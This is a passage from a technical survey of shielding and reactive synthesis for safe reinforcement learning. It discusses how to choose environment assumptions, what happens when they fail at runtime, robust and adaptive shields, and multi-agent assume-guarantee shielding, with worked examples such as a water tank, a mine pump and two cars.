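One way to exclude the strange assumption about the wind is to forbid assumptions that refer to the agent's actions. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* calls an assumption ensurable if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does, and an input assumption if it restricts only the sequence of the environment's signals. Any input assumption that allows at least one run is ensurable, but many ensurable assumptions depend on what the agent does.

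The paper gives the example of a system that must keep *o₁* on until *i₁* arrives. The assumption "*i₁* arrives at some point if and only if *o₁* is on at some point" is ensurable and sufficient, and it makes sense if the environment reacts to the system. If the environment behaves independently, "*i₁* eventually arrives" is more appropriate.

The wind is independent of the drone, so the drone's designer should use an input assumption. For a drone that starts in 4A of the fragment, "there is no gust at the first step" is sufficient, because the drone can fly north to 4B. The designer can compare this assumption with a weather report. By contrast, "there is no gust when the drone flies north from 4A" is ensurable in the game, but only because the game lets the environment choose the wind based on the drone's position.

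Restricting the kind of assumption still leaves a choice to make. The paper proves that every admissible strategy corresponds to an optimal ensurable assumption, meaning one that no other ensurable assumption improves on, and vice versa. Some specifications have infinitely many optimal assumptions. In one of the paper's games, the agent decides how long to wait before making a certain move, and one of the environment's replies to that move is fatal. For every number *n*, the paper gives an optimal assumption that excludes the fatal reply only if the agent has waited exactly *n* steps. None of these assumptions is weaker than another, and there is no obvious reason to believe one over the others.

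The paper suggests two ways for the designer to guide the choice. One is to supply scenarios, which are examples of behaviour that the environment may show and that the finished system should handle as described. The other is to start with a sufficient assumption that seems reasonable and let an algorithm weaken it as far as possible.

The example for the second method is a sender that repeats each packet over an unreliable network until it receives an acknowledgement. An engineer might begin by assuming that the network never loses two packets in a row. The weakened assumption is that there is no point after which the network loses every packet. A sender designed for the weaker assumption also works after two or more losses in a row.

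Any evidence that the original assumption holds also supports the weakened one, because the weakened assumption allows every run that the original allowed. An engineer who has good reason to believe that the network never loses two packets in a row therefore has good reason to expect the new sender to work there. The algorithm that weakens an ensurable assumption takes exponential time in the worst case.

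### Finding assumptions from counterstrategies

Methods for GR(1) specifications usually search for assumptions step by step. They compute a counterstrategy, generate several formulas that would each exclude it, and add one of these to the specification as an assumption. If the result is still unrealizable, they repeat the process with a new counterstrategy. The search can find only assumptions that the formula-generation method can produce, so it may miss the weakest one.

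The search can also accumulate assumptions that are no longer needed. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) show this in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* with another system that handles requests. The environment controls a signal *cl* (clear), which has the same effect on grants as *cancel* in the earlier example. The system controls *gr* (grant) and *val* (valid data). It must turn *val* off whenever *cl* is on, and it must turn *gr* and *val* on together infinitely often.

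The first counterstrategy keeps *cl* on forever, so the search adds the assumption GF(¬cl). The environment can still win by clearing at every second step. The system may grant only if *cl* was off at the previous step, and the data can be valid only if *cl* is off now, so these two conditions never hold together. The search then adds G(¬val → X ¬cl), which forbids the environment from clearing right after a step where *val* is off.

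The two assumptions together are sufficient, but so is the second one alone. The system can keep *val* off for two steps, which forces the environment to leave *cl* off at the step after each. It can then turn on *gr* and *val* together. The standard search never tries the second assumption by itself because it never removes formulas it has added.

As it searches, Cavezza and colleagues' algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes, and deletes an assumption if the others already exclude all the same ones. Deleting an assumption can only make the set weaker. A hybrid version also keeps the longer sets in the search, because some short solutions can be reached only through a long one.

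They ran each method for 24 hours on six unrealizable specifications. Three describe a bus arbiter for 2, 4 or 8 devices, and the others describe robots. The table shows how many solutions each method found and, in brackets, the most common number of added assumptions in a solution:

| Specification | Standard search | Minimal search | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, 2 devices | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
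| Bus, 4 devices | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| Bus, 8 devices | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Colour-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

The minimal search found fewer solutions than the standard search, but they were usually shorter. For the bus with 4 devices, every solution from the standard search added at least three assumptions. The minimal search found a solution with only one, that the bus is never unready for two steps in a row. An engineer can check this assumption against the hardware documentation much more easily than a list of four or five formulas. For the bus with 8 devices, the minimal search found nothing within 24 hours. The hybrid search found three solutions, one of which made all ten solutions from the standard search redundant.

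For the self-balancing robot, the standard search returned 896 solutions. Some may be equivalent, because Cavezza and colleagues counted formulas as different if they were written differently. The designer still has to choose from a long list, and the length of a solution is a poor guide to whether it is true. In the example above, the shorter solution depends on the environment not clearing after it receives invalid data, but real clients might do the opposite.

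The search also accepts some assumptions that the system can exploit, because it checks that the new specification is realizable and that the assumptions do not contradict one another, but not that they are ensurable. The designer can test ensurability separately with the well-separation analysis described earlier, which *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses for synthesized robot controllers.

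### When the designer controls the environment too

The assumption that the second drone never flies into the agent is hard to justify if a stranger is flying that drone. If the same team writes the software for both drones, they can make the assumption a requirement for the second drone. The assumption's weakness is then an advantage, because it leaves the second drone as much freedom as possible.

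Anand and colleagues designed their method for this use. They want an assumption to be sufficient, ensurable and permissive. An assumption is permissive if it allows every run that satisfies the system's specification. A non-permissive assumption could rule out the only way for the two components to work together.

In one of their examples, the first component needs the play to stay within two states, *v₁* and *v₂*, from some point onwards, and the second needs it to stay in *v₁* alone. Both are satisfied if the play settles in *v₁*. One sufficient assumption for the first component is that, if the play visits *v₁* infinitely often, the second component also makes a certain other move infinitely often. This prevents the play from settling in *v₁*, so the second component could not satisfy both the assumption and its own specification. The permissive assumption is that the second component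 makes the harmful move only finitely often, which is compatible with both specifications.

The fair moves of Chatterjee and colleagues can be too strict for the same reason. Suppose the environment has two moves that each lead to the system's goal. Marking both as fair requires the environment to make each infinitely often, although either would be enough. Anand and colleagues replace the two marks with a "live group", which requires the environment to make at least one of the moves infinitely often if it keeps having the opportunity.

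Allowing more runs also makes the computation easier. Anand and colleagues avoid the NP-hard problem because they do not look for the smallest set of restrictions. Their algorithm starts from the cooperative region. For a game with *n* states, it takes time proportional to at most *n*² for safety games and at most *n*⁴ for parity games, which can express every temporal-logic requirement.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) computes a strategy for every subset of the assumptions that the environment might fulfil, then mixes these strategies at runtime according to how the environment behaves. The designer therefore doesn't have to commit to one set of assumptions in advance. The method still works best with a short list, because ten assumptions already have 1,024 subsets.

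## What happens when an assumption fails while the agent is running?

Suppose the designer of the water tank assumes that the inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second and builds a shield for the original holding time of three seconds. In this model, the level rises by at most 3 litres before the agent may close the valve again, so the shield permits opening at levels up to 96 instead of 93. If the pipe actually delivers 2 litres a second and nobody draws water, opening the valve at 96 raises the level to 98, 100 and then 102, which is 2 litres more than the tank can hold.

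The error first appears in the reading of 98, one second after the valve opens. The model allows only 96 or 97 at that point, so the game moves to the paradise state, and from then on the shield permits every action. The agent could still prevent the overflow by breaking the holding rule and closing the valve immediately, but the shield does not force it to.

In other runs, the warning comes too late. If the inflow is 1 litre in each of the first two seconds and 2 litres in the third, the level goes from 96 to 97, 98 and then 100. The reading of 100 is the first to show that the assumption is false, and that level already violates the safety specification.

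### Undefined behaviour

The correctness proof doesn't cover runs that break the assumptions, so a synthesis tool may give the system any behaviour in those runs. In their 2014 survey, Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must grant two clients' requests immediately but never both at once, on the assumption that the clients never ask at the same time. The specification requires the guarantees only if this assumption holds, so if both clients ask together even once, the system is allowed to ignore all later requests. A tool that minimizes circuit size may produce a system that does this.

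When an assumption fails, a shield's behavior depends on how the programmer handled that case. The tank's shield then permits every action, but the mine pump's shield has no pump setting it can permit when high water and methane occur together. Its program needs an extra rule for that situation, such as allowing whatever the agent chooses, and the original proof does not cover that rule.

### What a monitor can detect

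A monitor is a program that compares observations with the assumptions. It can detect when a safety assumption is violated because a finite part of the run is enough to disprove such an assumption. In the tank, a rise of 2 litres in one second disproves the assumption about the inflow. The monitor would miss an inflow of 2 litres that coincides with an outflow of 1 litre, because the level then rises by only 1 litre. Missing this violation does no harm, since the shield's calculation depends only on changes in the level.

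No monitor can disprove a liveness assumption in finite time, because the expected event could always happen later. Georgescu and colleagues encountered this problem in an extended version of the mine pump, where high water must always recede eventually. The environment could prevent this by keeping methane in the mine forever. They therefore assumed that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row again and again. Their monitor can warn that this has not happened for a long time, but the warning does not trigger a repair.

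The warning can still be strong evidence that the mine has changed, even though the assumption could yet come true. In their simulation, methane clears with probability 0.25 at each step, so the chance that it persists for another 50 steps is about 1 in 1.8 million.

A failed liveness assumption usually endangers only the recurring goals, since safety guarantees can seldom depend on one.

### Weakening the assumption in advance

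A designer who doubts an assumption can design the system from the start to tolerate some violations. In *On Synthesizing Robust Discrete Controllers under Modeling Uncertainty*, Topcu, Ozay and colleagues (2012) consider transitions that are missing from the model and synthesize a controller that meets its specification even if those transitions occur. If the original specification is in GR(1), the one extended to cover these transitions is too, so the same kind of algorithm can solve it.

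According to Bloem and colleagues, this method weakens the safety assumptions as far as GR(1) synthesis allows without extra output signals, and in much finer steps than a person would. The controller then meets all its guarantees for any environment behaviour that the weakened assumptions permit, but it may violate those guarantees if the environment behaves in any other way.

The inflow assumption can be weakened a lot for the tank with the three-second holding time. A shield exists for inflows of up to 32 litres a second, because the agent can open the valve at level 1 and the level then reaches at most 97. However, that shield would permit opening only at level 3 or below. This may be acceptable for a controller, which needs just one safe strategy, but a shield is supposed to leave the agent as many safe actions as possible, so its designer has to weigh tolerance of higher inflows against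 conservatism.

Weakening the assumption in fine steps reduces this conflict. Opening the valve at level 93 or below is safe even with an inflow of 2 litres a second. To keep the higher limit of 96, the designer needs the assumption only after the agent opens the valve at levels 94 to 96, and when it leaves the valve open at level 98. A high inflow at any other time no longer counts as a violation.

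### Tolerating a limited number of violations

Bloem and colleagues also describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu for synthesizing *k*-resilient systems. These systems meet their guarantees as long as at most *k* violations of the safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover.

In the tank, each second in which the level rises by 2 litres is one violation. A *k*-resilient shield must leave room for 3 + *k* litres, so the limit for opening the valve is 95 for *k* = 1, 94 for *k* = 2 and 93 for *k* = 3. At *k* = 3, the shield tolerates a violation in every second of the holding time, so it is as restrictive as a shield built without the assumption.

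The limit of 98 litres found earlier allows 48 violations in each 50-second holding time. When a system has several assumptions, tolerating more violations of one may reduce the number it can tolerate of the others. Ehlers and Topcu's method lists every combination of tolerances in which none can be increased without reducing another, and the designer chooses one.

*k*-resilience depends on violations being rare. It suits an occasional pressure surge, but not a pipe that is permanently wider than the designer thought. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) uses a similar relaxation, which allows at most *k* violations within the last *b* steps. Its controllers are also designed to keep their guarantees as much as possible when the environment exceeds this limit. In its experiments, relaxing the assumptions markedly affected how well the controllers kept their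 guarantees on average.

*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* computes strategies that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible, without fixing the number in advance. These strategies need no more memory than ordinary winning ones.

Designers can also add what Bloem and colleagues call "recovery transitions" to a finished system. These let the system continue after a violation if it can still meet its guarantees once the environment behaves as assumed again. For example, the tank's shield could respond to the earlier jump from 60 to 65 litres by continuing from level 65 instead of entering the paradise state. The same method fails after a jump from 96 to 98 litres with two seconds of holding time left, because even an inflow of 1 litre a second would take the level to 100. Recovery transitions rely on whatever margin exists when the violation occurs, whereas a *k*-resilient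 system is designed to keep a margin during normal operation.

### Limiting the damage

Some violations make it impossible to keep every guarantee. Robust synthesis aims to keep the damage in proportion to the violation. For safety properties, a natural measure compares the number of steps at which the environment breaks an assumption with the number at which the system breaks a guarantee. In the example with two clients, a robust system would refuse one of the simultaneous requests and then continue normally, so one violation by the environment would cause one by the system.

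Other methods make different promises:

- Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, ensure that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees.
- *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) requires the system to return to normal with as few errors as possible after a temporary violation. If a liveness assumption fails, the system must still meet as many guarantees as possible.
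- Majumdar, Render and Tabuada (2011), in *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis*, measure distances between states and keep the effect of a bounded disturbance proportional to its size. Their controllers can tolerate infinitely many brief errors, provided that these are rare enough.

The value of such a promise depends on how bad a single failure would be. A device that occasionally waits an extra step for access to a shared connection may suffer no harm. But a promise of finitely many violations still allows a drone to crash once, so the drone's designer needs a method that keeps the guarantee itself, such as *k*-resilience.

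Bloem and colleagues add that robust synthesis optimizes only for the worst case. If the worst environment would cause three errors, the objective does not reward the system for avoiding the second and third when the actual environment is milder.

### Repairing the specification during operation

Tolerance built in beforehand covers only violations that the designer allowed for. Georgescu and colleagues instead change the specification when a violation occurs. They still require the engineer to supply an initial GR(1) specification, from which a synthesis tool builds the first shield. While the agent runs, a monitor called the environment checker compares each observation with the assumptions. If one of them fails, the system pauses the agent and starts a repair:

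1. **Weaken the assumptions.** A learning program receives the run up to the violation as an example of possible behaviour and proposes weaker assumptions that allow it.
2. **Check the guarantees.** The synthesis tool tests whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, the repair goes straight to step 4.
3. **Weaken the guarantees.** Otherwise, the tool computes a counterstrategy, and the learning program looks for weaker guarantees that this counterstrategy does not defeat. This step may take several rounds.
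4. **Build a new shield.** The tool synthesizes a shield from the repaired specification, and the agent continues.

The learning program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples. It tries smaller changes first and drops a guarantee only if they all fail.

In the mine pump, the repair starts when high water and methane occur together. The learning program removes the assumption that this never happens, and the synthesis tool finds that the two guarantees now conflict. The repair then keeps the methane guarantee and weakens the high-water guarantee, so the pump has to run after a high-water reading only if there was no methane.

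### The mine pump experiment

Georgescu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated mine where the water inflow, the presence of methane and the electricity price change at random. The agent pays for pumping and for switching the pump on or off, and is penalized for high water. During training, high water and methane never occurred together, but during evaluation they could.

The agents learned with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200,000 steps. Georgescu and colleagues repeated the training with 10 random seeds and evaluated the agents over 20 episodes. The comparison also included two fixed controllers that do not learn, and two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that train agents to respect constraints but do not block actions. In the table, success is the share of episodes in which the agent met the repaired guarantees throughout:

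| Controller or agent | Evaluation reward | Evaluation success | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0.00 | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 1.00 | – |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0.00 | – |
| DQN with a static shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0.00 | 40% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 | 19% |
| CPO | −780 | 0.01 | – |
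| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 0.01 | – |

The static and adaptive shields both had a success rate of 1.00 in training, but in evaluation the static shield's rate fell to zero while the adaptive shield's stayed at 1.00. Their rewards differed by 18 points, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the gap may be due to chance. The adaptive shield received much more reward than the fixed controller with the repaired specification, because its agent could decide when to pump within the rules.

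The static shield failed because it allowed whatever action the agent chose when the guarantees conflicted. It met the high-water guarantee in every evaluation episode and the methane guarantee in none, although the agent spent about 99 per cent of its time in the winning region. A single rule that kept the pump off whenever methane was present would have prevented these failures.

The experiment did not include a DQN agent whose shield used the repaired specification from the start, so it shows that the agent needed a rule for the conflict, but not that finding the rule during operation is better than writing it beforehand. The advantage of repairing the specification during operation is that the designer doesn't have to foresee the conflict.

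### The Seaquest experiment

The second experiment included the missing comparison. It used the Atari game Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The tank holds 64 units, and the original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit per step under water. In evaluation, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 units.

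The agents trained for 10 million steps with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, and each result is an average over five seeds. Success here means only that the oxygen never ran out. The reward column includes standard errors:

| Agent | Evaluation reward | Evaluation success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| PPO, shield that ignores depth | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.01 |
| PPO, static shield from the original specification | 0.0 | 0.00 |
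| PPO, shield repaired in advance | 75.6 ± 13.9 | 1.00 |
| PPO, adaptive shield | 58.8 ± 20.4 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22.5 ± 12.4 | 1.00 |

The adaptive shield was as safe as the one repaired in advance, and their rewards differed by less than the standard error of the difference. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were also safe, but Georgescu and colleagues attribute this to very conservative policies that earned little reward. The adaptive shield's agent earned far less than the 225 points it had averaged in training. Georgescu and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder conditions and the agent's limited ability to generalize to them.

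According to the published log of one repair, removing the assumption that faster consumption would not start at that point left the specification unrealizable. The repair then removed the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels, 68 and 92.

Arithmetic supports this choice. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a return trip to depth 68 takes 34 steps. The specification treats the faster oxygen consumption as permanent once it starts, so the trip would need 68 units, more than the tank holds. A return trip to the next level up, at depth 44, needs only 44 units. The success rate does not count rescues, so it would have been 1.00 even if the repair had removed all four rescue goals.

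### What protects the agent when the violation appears

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, that its assumptions allow the run that broke the old ones, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees become stricter. They conclude that the agent's current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent has a permitted action after the repair.

The tank example shows that this conclusion needs a further condition. After the level jumps from 96 to 98, a repair could raise the assumed maximum inflow to 2 litres a second. The new specification is realizable for a tank that starts half full, so the repair can leave the guarantees unchanged, and everything in the theorem holds. But the current state, level 98 with two seconds of holding time left, is outside the new winning region, because the level could reach 102 in that time.

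The proof sketch treats the run as if the new shield had controlled it from the start, but the old shield permitted the actions that led to level 98. The conclusion would follow if the repair checked realizability from the current state. Georgescu and colleagues describe the aim as a specification that is "realizable under the current violating trace", which suggests such a check, but the theorem does not state it. With this check, the tank repair would also have to weaken a guarantee, such as the holding rule.

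Even then, the repair would not protect the step at which the violation first appears. The old shield has already permitted the agent's action, and the environment responds before the repair can begin. This does no harm in the mine pump if the repair finishes before the next step. The guarantees there concern the pump's setting one step after the readings, so the new shield can still choose the right setting.

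In Seaquest, the change came early enough that the submarine could still surface from any depth. It had 48 units of oxygen left, and surfacing from the greatest depth, 92, takes at most 23 steps, which use 46 units at the faster rate. If the change had come at 40 units, the original shield would have allowed the submarine to be at depth 80 or below, where no repair could have preserved the oxygen guarantee.

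A designer can create such a margin deliberately. Suppose the tank's shield is 1-resilient, so it permits opening only up to level 95. Suppose also that an emergency rule closes the valve as soon as the monitor detects a violation, even during the holding time. In the worst case, the violation comes in the third second, and the level reaches 95 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 99. The valve then closes, so the tank doesn't overflow even if the inflow stays high permanently. Suspending the holding rule in emergencies lets the designer permit opening at two more levels than the original shield does.

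The repair also takes time. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated learning and synthesis can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A simulator can be stopped during a repair, but a real tank keeps filling, so a physical system would need a safe way to pause, such as the emergency rule for the valve.

### What a weakened guarantee means

Under the repaired specification, the mine pump stays off whenever methane is present, even if the water is high. In the simulation, the water can rise from the high-water mark of 10 units to the maximum of 18 in four steps, and a methane episode lasts four steps on average. The mine could therefore fill up without the agent violating the repaired specification. The success rate of 1.00 means that the agent always met these weaker guarantees. No agent could have met the original guarantees after readings of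 both high water and methane.

The theorem would also allow a repair that keeps the high-water guarantee and lets the pump run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the high-water guarantee because they consider pumping in methane highly dangerous. The formulas do not contain this judgement, so a designer who wants repairs to run unattended should decide in advance which guarantees matter most. An engineer can review the choice in the repair log, but only after the agent has started to act on it.

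Repairs can also make a shield permanently more conservative. Each repair leaves the assumptions the same or weaker, and the published algorithm has no step that restores an assumption. A single false reading from a methane sensor could cause a repair to remove a true assumption about the mine, and the agent would then needlessly work under a weaker guarantee.

Changing the assumptions as little as possible can also lead to repeated repairs. If the tank's inflow grew from 1 litre a second to 2, then 3, then 4, each increase could break the latest assumption and require another repair. Removing the assumption would avoid these repeated failures, but might mean giving up more of the guarantees.

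### Learning the model from experience

Some shields use a model built from the agent's own experience instead of an engineer's model. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build such a model and regularly rebuild the shield as the model grows. The designer still supplies the safety specification.

The algorithm records sequences of actions and observations as a tree and merges states that appear to behave alike, which lets the shield generalize. If opening the valve at one high water level caused an overflow, the shield may also block opening it at a similar level where the agent has never tried it. When there is little data, merging too readily would also block harmless actions, so the algorithm merges two states only if a sufficiently long sequence of identical behaviour supports it.

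In the game, the shield treats any transition not yet observed as safe. Otherwise it would block every untried action, and the agent could not explore. The environment is still assumed to be hostile when it chooses among observed transitions, so the shield blocks an action if even one observed response leads to a violation. For the tank, the shield would initially permit opening the valve at level 99. It could block this only after the agent had caused an overflow there or in a state that the algorithm classified as similar.

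Waga and colleagues tested the shield on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. On average, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in every task compared with learning without a shield, but by very different amounts. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77 per cent. In a small grid world with another robot that moved at random, it fell by about 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623.

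A learned model can also be too pessimistic. In the grid world, the final agents earned an average reward of 0.07 with a shield and 0.37 without one, and the share of safe test episodes fell from 80 to 73 per cent with the shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield sometimes blocked useful exploration because it generalized too far. Rebuilding the shield also took time, and the average total running time in the water tank task rose from 31 to 101 minutes.

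The shield guarantees safety once the learned model includes every behaviour of the real system. Waga and colleagues argue that this eventually happens for the actions the shield permits, if the agent keeps exploring all of them and the episodes are long enough. Their argument does not give a number of steps after which the operator can rely on the shield. It also assumes that the same sequence of actions by the agent and the environment always produces the same result, so an unobserved change in the system itself could make new data contradict old data.

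### Updating probabilities or parameters

Other methods keep the model's structure and update only its probabilities, such as a 2021 method by Pranger and others, mentioned by Georgescu and colleagues, that updates the transition probabilities of a fixed abstract MDP. This can correct a model that underestimates the probability of a high inflow, but it cannot add a missing transition, such as one from level 96 to level 98. A guarantee based on the updated probabilities requires the model to contain all the relevant transitions and the estimates to be accurate enough.

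*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng et al., 2025) adjusts bounded parameters within a fixed proof. A simple proof of this kind for the tank would show that opening the valve at level *L* is safe if *L* + 3*c* ≤ 99, where *c* is an upper limit on the inflow per second. If a measurement raised *c* from 1 to 2, the limit for opening the valve would immediately fall from 96 to 93, without a new search for a strategy.

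The proof would then cover every later opening, as long as the new value of *c* was an upper limit, but not a valve the agent had already opened at level 96. It also would not help if the problem was something the formula left out, such as a leak.

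## What can a shield assume when its environment contains other agents?

A designer who also controls another agent, such as the second drone in the corridor, can turn an assumption about that agent into a requirement that the agent's own shield enforces. A shield that treats the other agent as hostile guards against moves that the other agent's shield would block anyway.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the cost with two agents that each choose 0 or 1:

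| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | safe, best for the team | unsafe |

If each shield treats the other agent as hostile, it has to block 1, because the other agent might also choose 1. This leaves only one of the three safe combinations, and not the best one. Yet since both shields block 1, neither agent can make the choice that the other's shield guards against. The loss grows with the size of the team. If at most one of ten agents may choose 1, there are 11 safe combinations, but shields that assume hostility still allow only one.

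Requiring agent 2 to always choose 0 solves the problem. Agent 1's shield can then permit both actions, and the team can reach its best combination.

### Two cars

Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, one behind the other, and the follower can brake at 5 m/s². A car that brakes at *a* m/s² from speed *v* stops after *v*²/2*a* metres, so the follower needs 400/10 = 40 m. Ignoring reaction time, the gap must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

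| What the follower's shield assumes about the leader | Leader's stopping distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| It may stop dead | 0 m | 40 m |
| It brakes at no more than 10 m/s² | 20 m | 20 m |
| It brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 25 m | 15 m |

If the follower assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and keeps a gap of 15 m, but the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the cars collide. The leader stops after 20 m, and the follower hits it after travelling 35 m, still moving at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35) ≈ 7 m/s.

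The leader's designer can turn the assumption into a guarantee by removing braking above 8 m/s² from the leader's game and recomputing its winning region. The leader's shield then never permits harder braking and keeps the leader out of situations where only harder braking would help. If the leader can physically brake at up to 10 m/s², this limit increases its stopping distance from 20 to 25 m, so it has to stay 5 m further from anything ahead that might be stationary. The follower can drive 5 m closer than behind a leader that uses its full brakes, and 25 m closer than behind a hostile one.

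A limit on braking does not cover crashes, because a leader that hits a wall stops much faster than it could by braking. So the follower also relies on the leader's shield to prevent crashes. The leader may rely on the follower not to ram it from behind, in which case each car's safety depends on the other's.

### When circular reliance is sound

Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving each component's guarantee from the guarantees of the others. For safety properties, this is sound if each agent stays correct for one step longer than the others have been correct, even though the reasoning can look circular.

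Suppose two drones fly in formation. Both start at 50 m, and every second each moves to the height the other had one second earlier. Each drone then satisfies the rule "if the other drone has stayed at 50 m or above up to second *t*, this drone stays at 50 m or above up to second *t* + 1". Given the starting height, it follows that neither drone ever drops below 50 m. If one did, there would be a first second at which this happened. Both drones would have been at 50 m or above until then, so by the rule, both would still be at 50 m or above at that second, which is a contradiction.

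The extra step is necessary because the plain implications "if B never drops, A never drops" and "if A never drops, B never drops" are both true when the two drones drop together. A rule that kept each drone correct only for as long as the other is correct would also allow both to fail at the same second.

The argument fails for liveness. Suppose each drone must eventually climb to 60 m. Each satisfies "if the other drone eventually climbs, so does this one", since it copies the other's height. But both can stay at 50 m forever, each waiting for the other. The safety proof relied on there being a first second at which something went wrong, and a liveness failure has no such second. To prevent this deadlock, the designer has to make one drone climb without waiting for the other.

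### Between hostility and full cooperation

Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed assume-guarantee synthesis in 2007. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the algorithm looks for two processes, P₁ with specification φ₁ and P₂ with specification φ₂, that meet two conditions:

- Running together, they satisfy both specifications.
- Each also satisfies its own specification alongside any replacement for the other process, provided that the replacement satisfies the other specification.

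The joint condition excludes pairs like the two waiting drones. The condition about replacements distinguishes the method from full cooperation, where each process only has to work with one particular partner. In the car example, if the follower knew that the leader's current software never braked harder than 6 m/s², it could keep a gap of 6.7 m. That gap would become unsafe if an update let the leader brake at 8 m/s², even though this is still within the agreed limit.

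Bloem and colleagues give an example in which P₁ controls the signal *o₁* and P₂ controls *o₂*. Specification φ₁ requires *o₁* to be on infinitely often but never two steps in a row. Specification φ₂ requires *o₂* to be on exactly one step after each time *o₁* is on.

Under full cooperation, P₁ might turn *o₁* on every third step while P₂ counts to three. If P₁ instead turned *o₁* on every second step, φ₁ would still hold but P₂ would fail. Assume-guarantee synthesis rules out this counting strategy and requires P₂ to read *o₁* and copy it one step later, which works for every P₁.

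The variant with no solution adds to φ₂ the requirement that *o₂* must never be off at two steps in a row. The two processes can still cooperate if P₁ turns *o₁* on at every second step. But φ₁ also allows a P₁ that turns *o₁* on at every third step, and then *o₂* has to be off at two steps in a row, so no P₂ works with both versions of P₁.

The designer could restore a solution by adding the matching requirement to φ₁, that *o₁* is never off at two steps in a row. P₁ then has to alternate, and P₂ can start with *o₂* on and copy from there. The table shows whether a suitable P₂ exists in each case:

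| Specification | P₁ is hostile | P₁ satisfies φ₁ | P₁ is one chosen partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes |
| *o₂* never off twice in a row | no | no | yes |
| *o₁* and *o₂* never off twice in a row | no | yes | yes |

The last row resembles the two-car example, where the leader limits its braking so that the follower can keep a shorter gap.

### One shield for the whole team

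A designer can avoid assumptions about how agents will act toward each other by giving the whole team a single shield. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) calls this a centralized shield. In its safety game, one player chooses all the agents' actions, so no agent is treated as hostile to another. If the agents choose an unsafe combination, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

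This shield must see and control every agent's action, and the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize one for more than two agents in their grid maps.

Factored shields each monitor one area, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join another. If either shield denies the request, the agent stays where it is. This brings back some worst-case reasoning at the borders, because each shield has to allow for the possibility that an agent requesting to leave will have to stay.

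They tested both kinds in four maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents learned with CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent takes the others into account only where conflicts occur. The results are averages over 10 evaluation episodes and 10 independent runs:

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a centralized shield | Reward with factored shields |
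|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Neither the centralized shield nor the factored shields allowed any collisions. In every map, agents earned at least as much reward with the centralized shield as with the factored ones, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the delay when agents switch shields.

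In two further tasks with four agents, only factored shields were feasible. They prevented all collisions during 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones.

### A separate shield for each agent

Agents that cannot communicate need shields that work independently. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) split a centralized shield into one shield per agent. According to Adalat and colleagues, the method starts in each state with one combination of actions known to be safe, then adds actions to each agent's permitted set as long as every combination of permitted actions remains safe.

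In the example with 0 and 1, the method could start with both agents choosing 0 and then also allow agent 1 to choose 1, after which it could not extend agent 2's set. The team would keep two of its three safe combinations, including the best one, whereas shields with hostile models keep only one. If the method extended agent 2's set first, the team would lose the best combination. Some loss is unavoidable because no pair of independent sets contains exactly the three safe combinations.

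Melcer and colleagues found that agents with these shields performed about as well as agents with centralized shields in several tasks. In grid worlds where agents had to avoid one another, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. But the designer has to compute the centralized shield first, so the method does not avoid the exponential computation.

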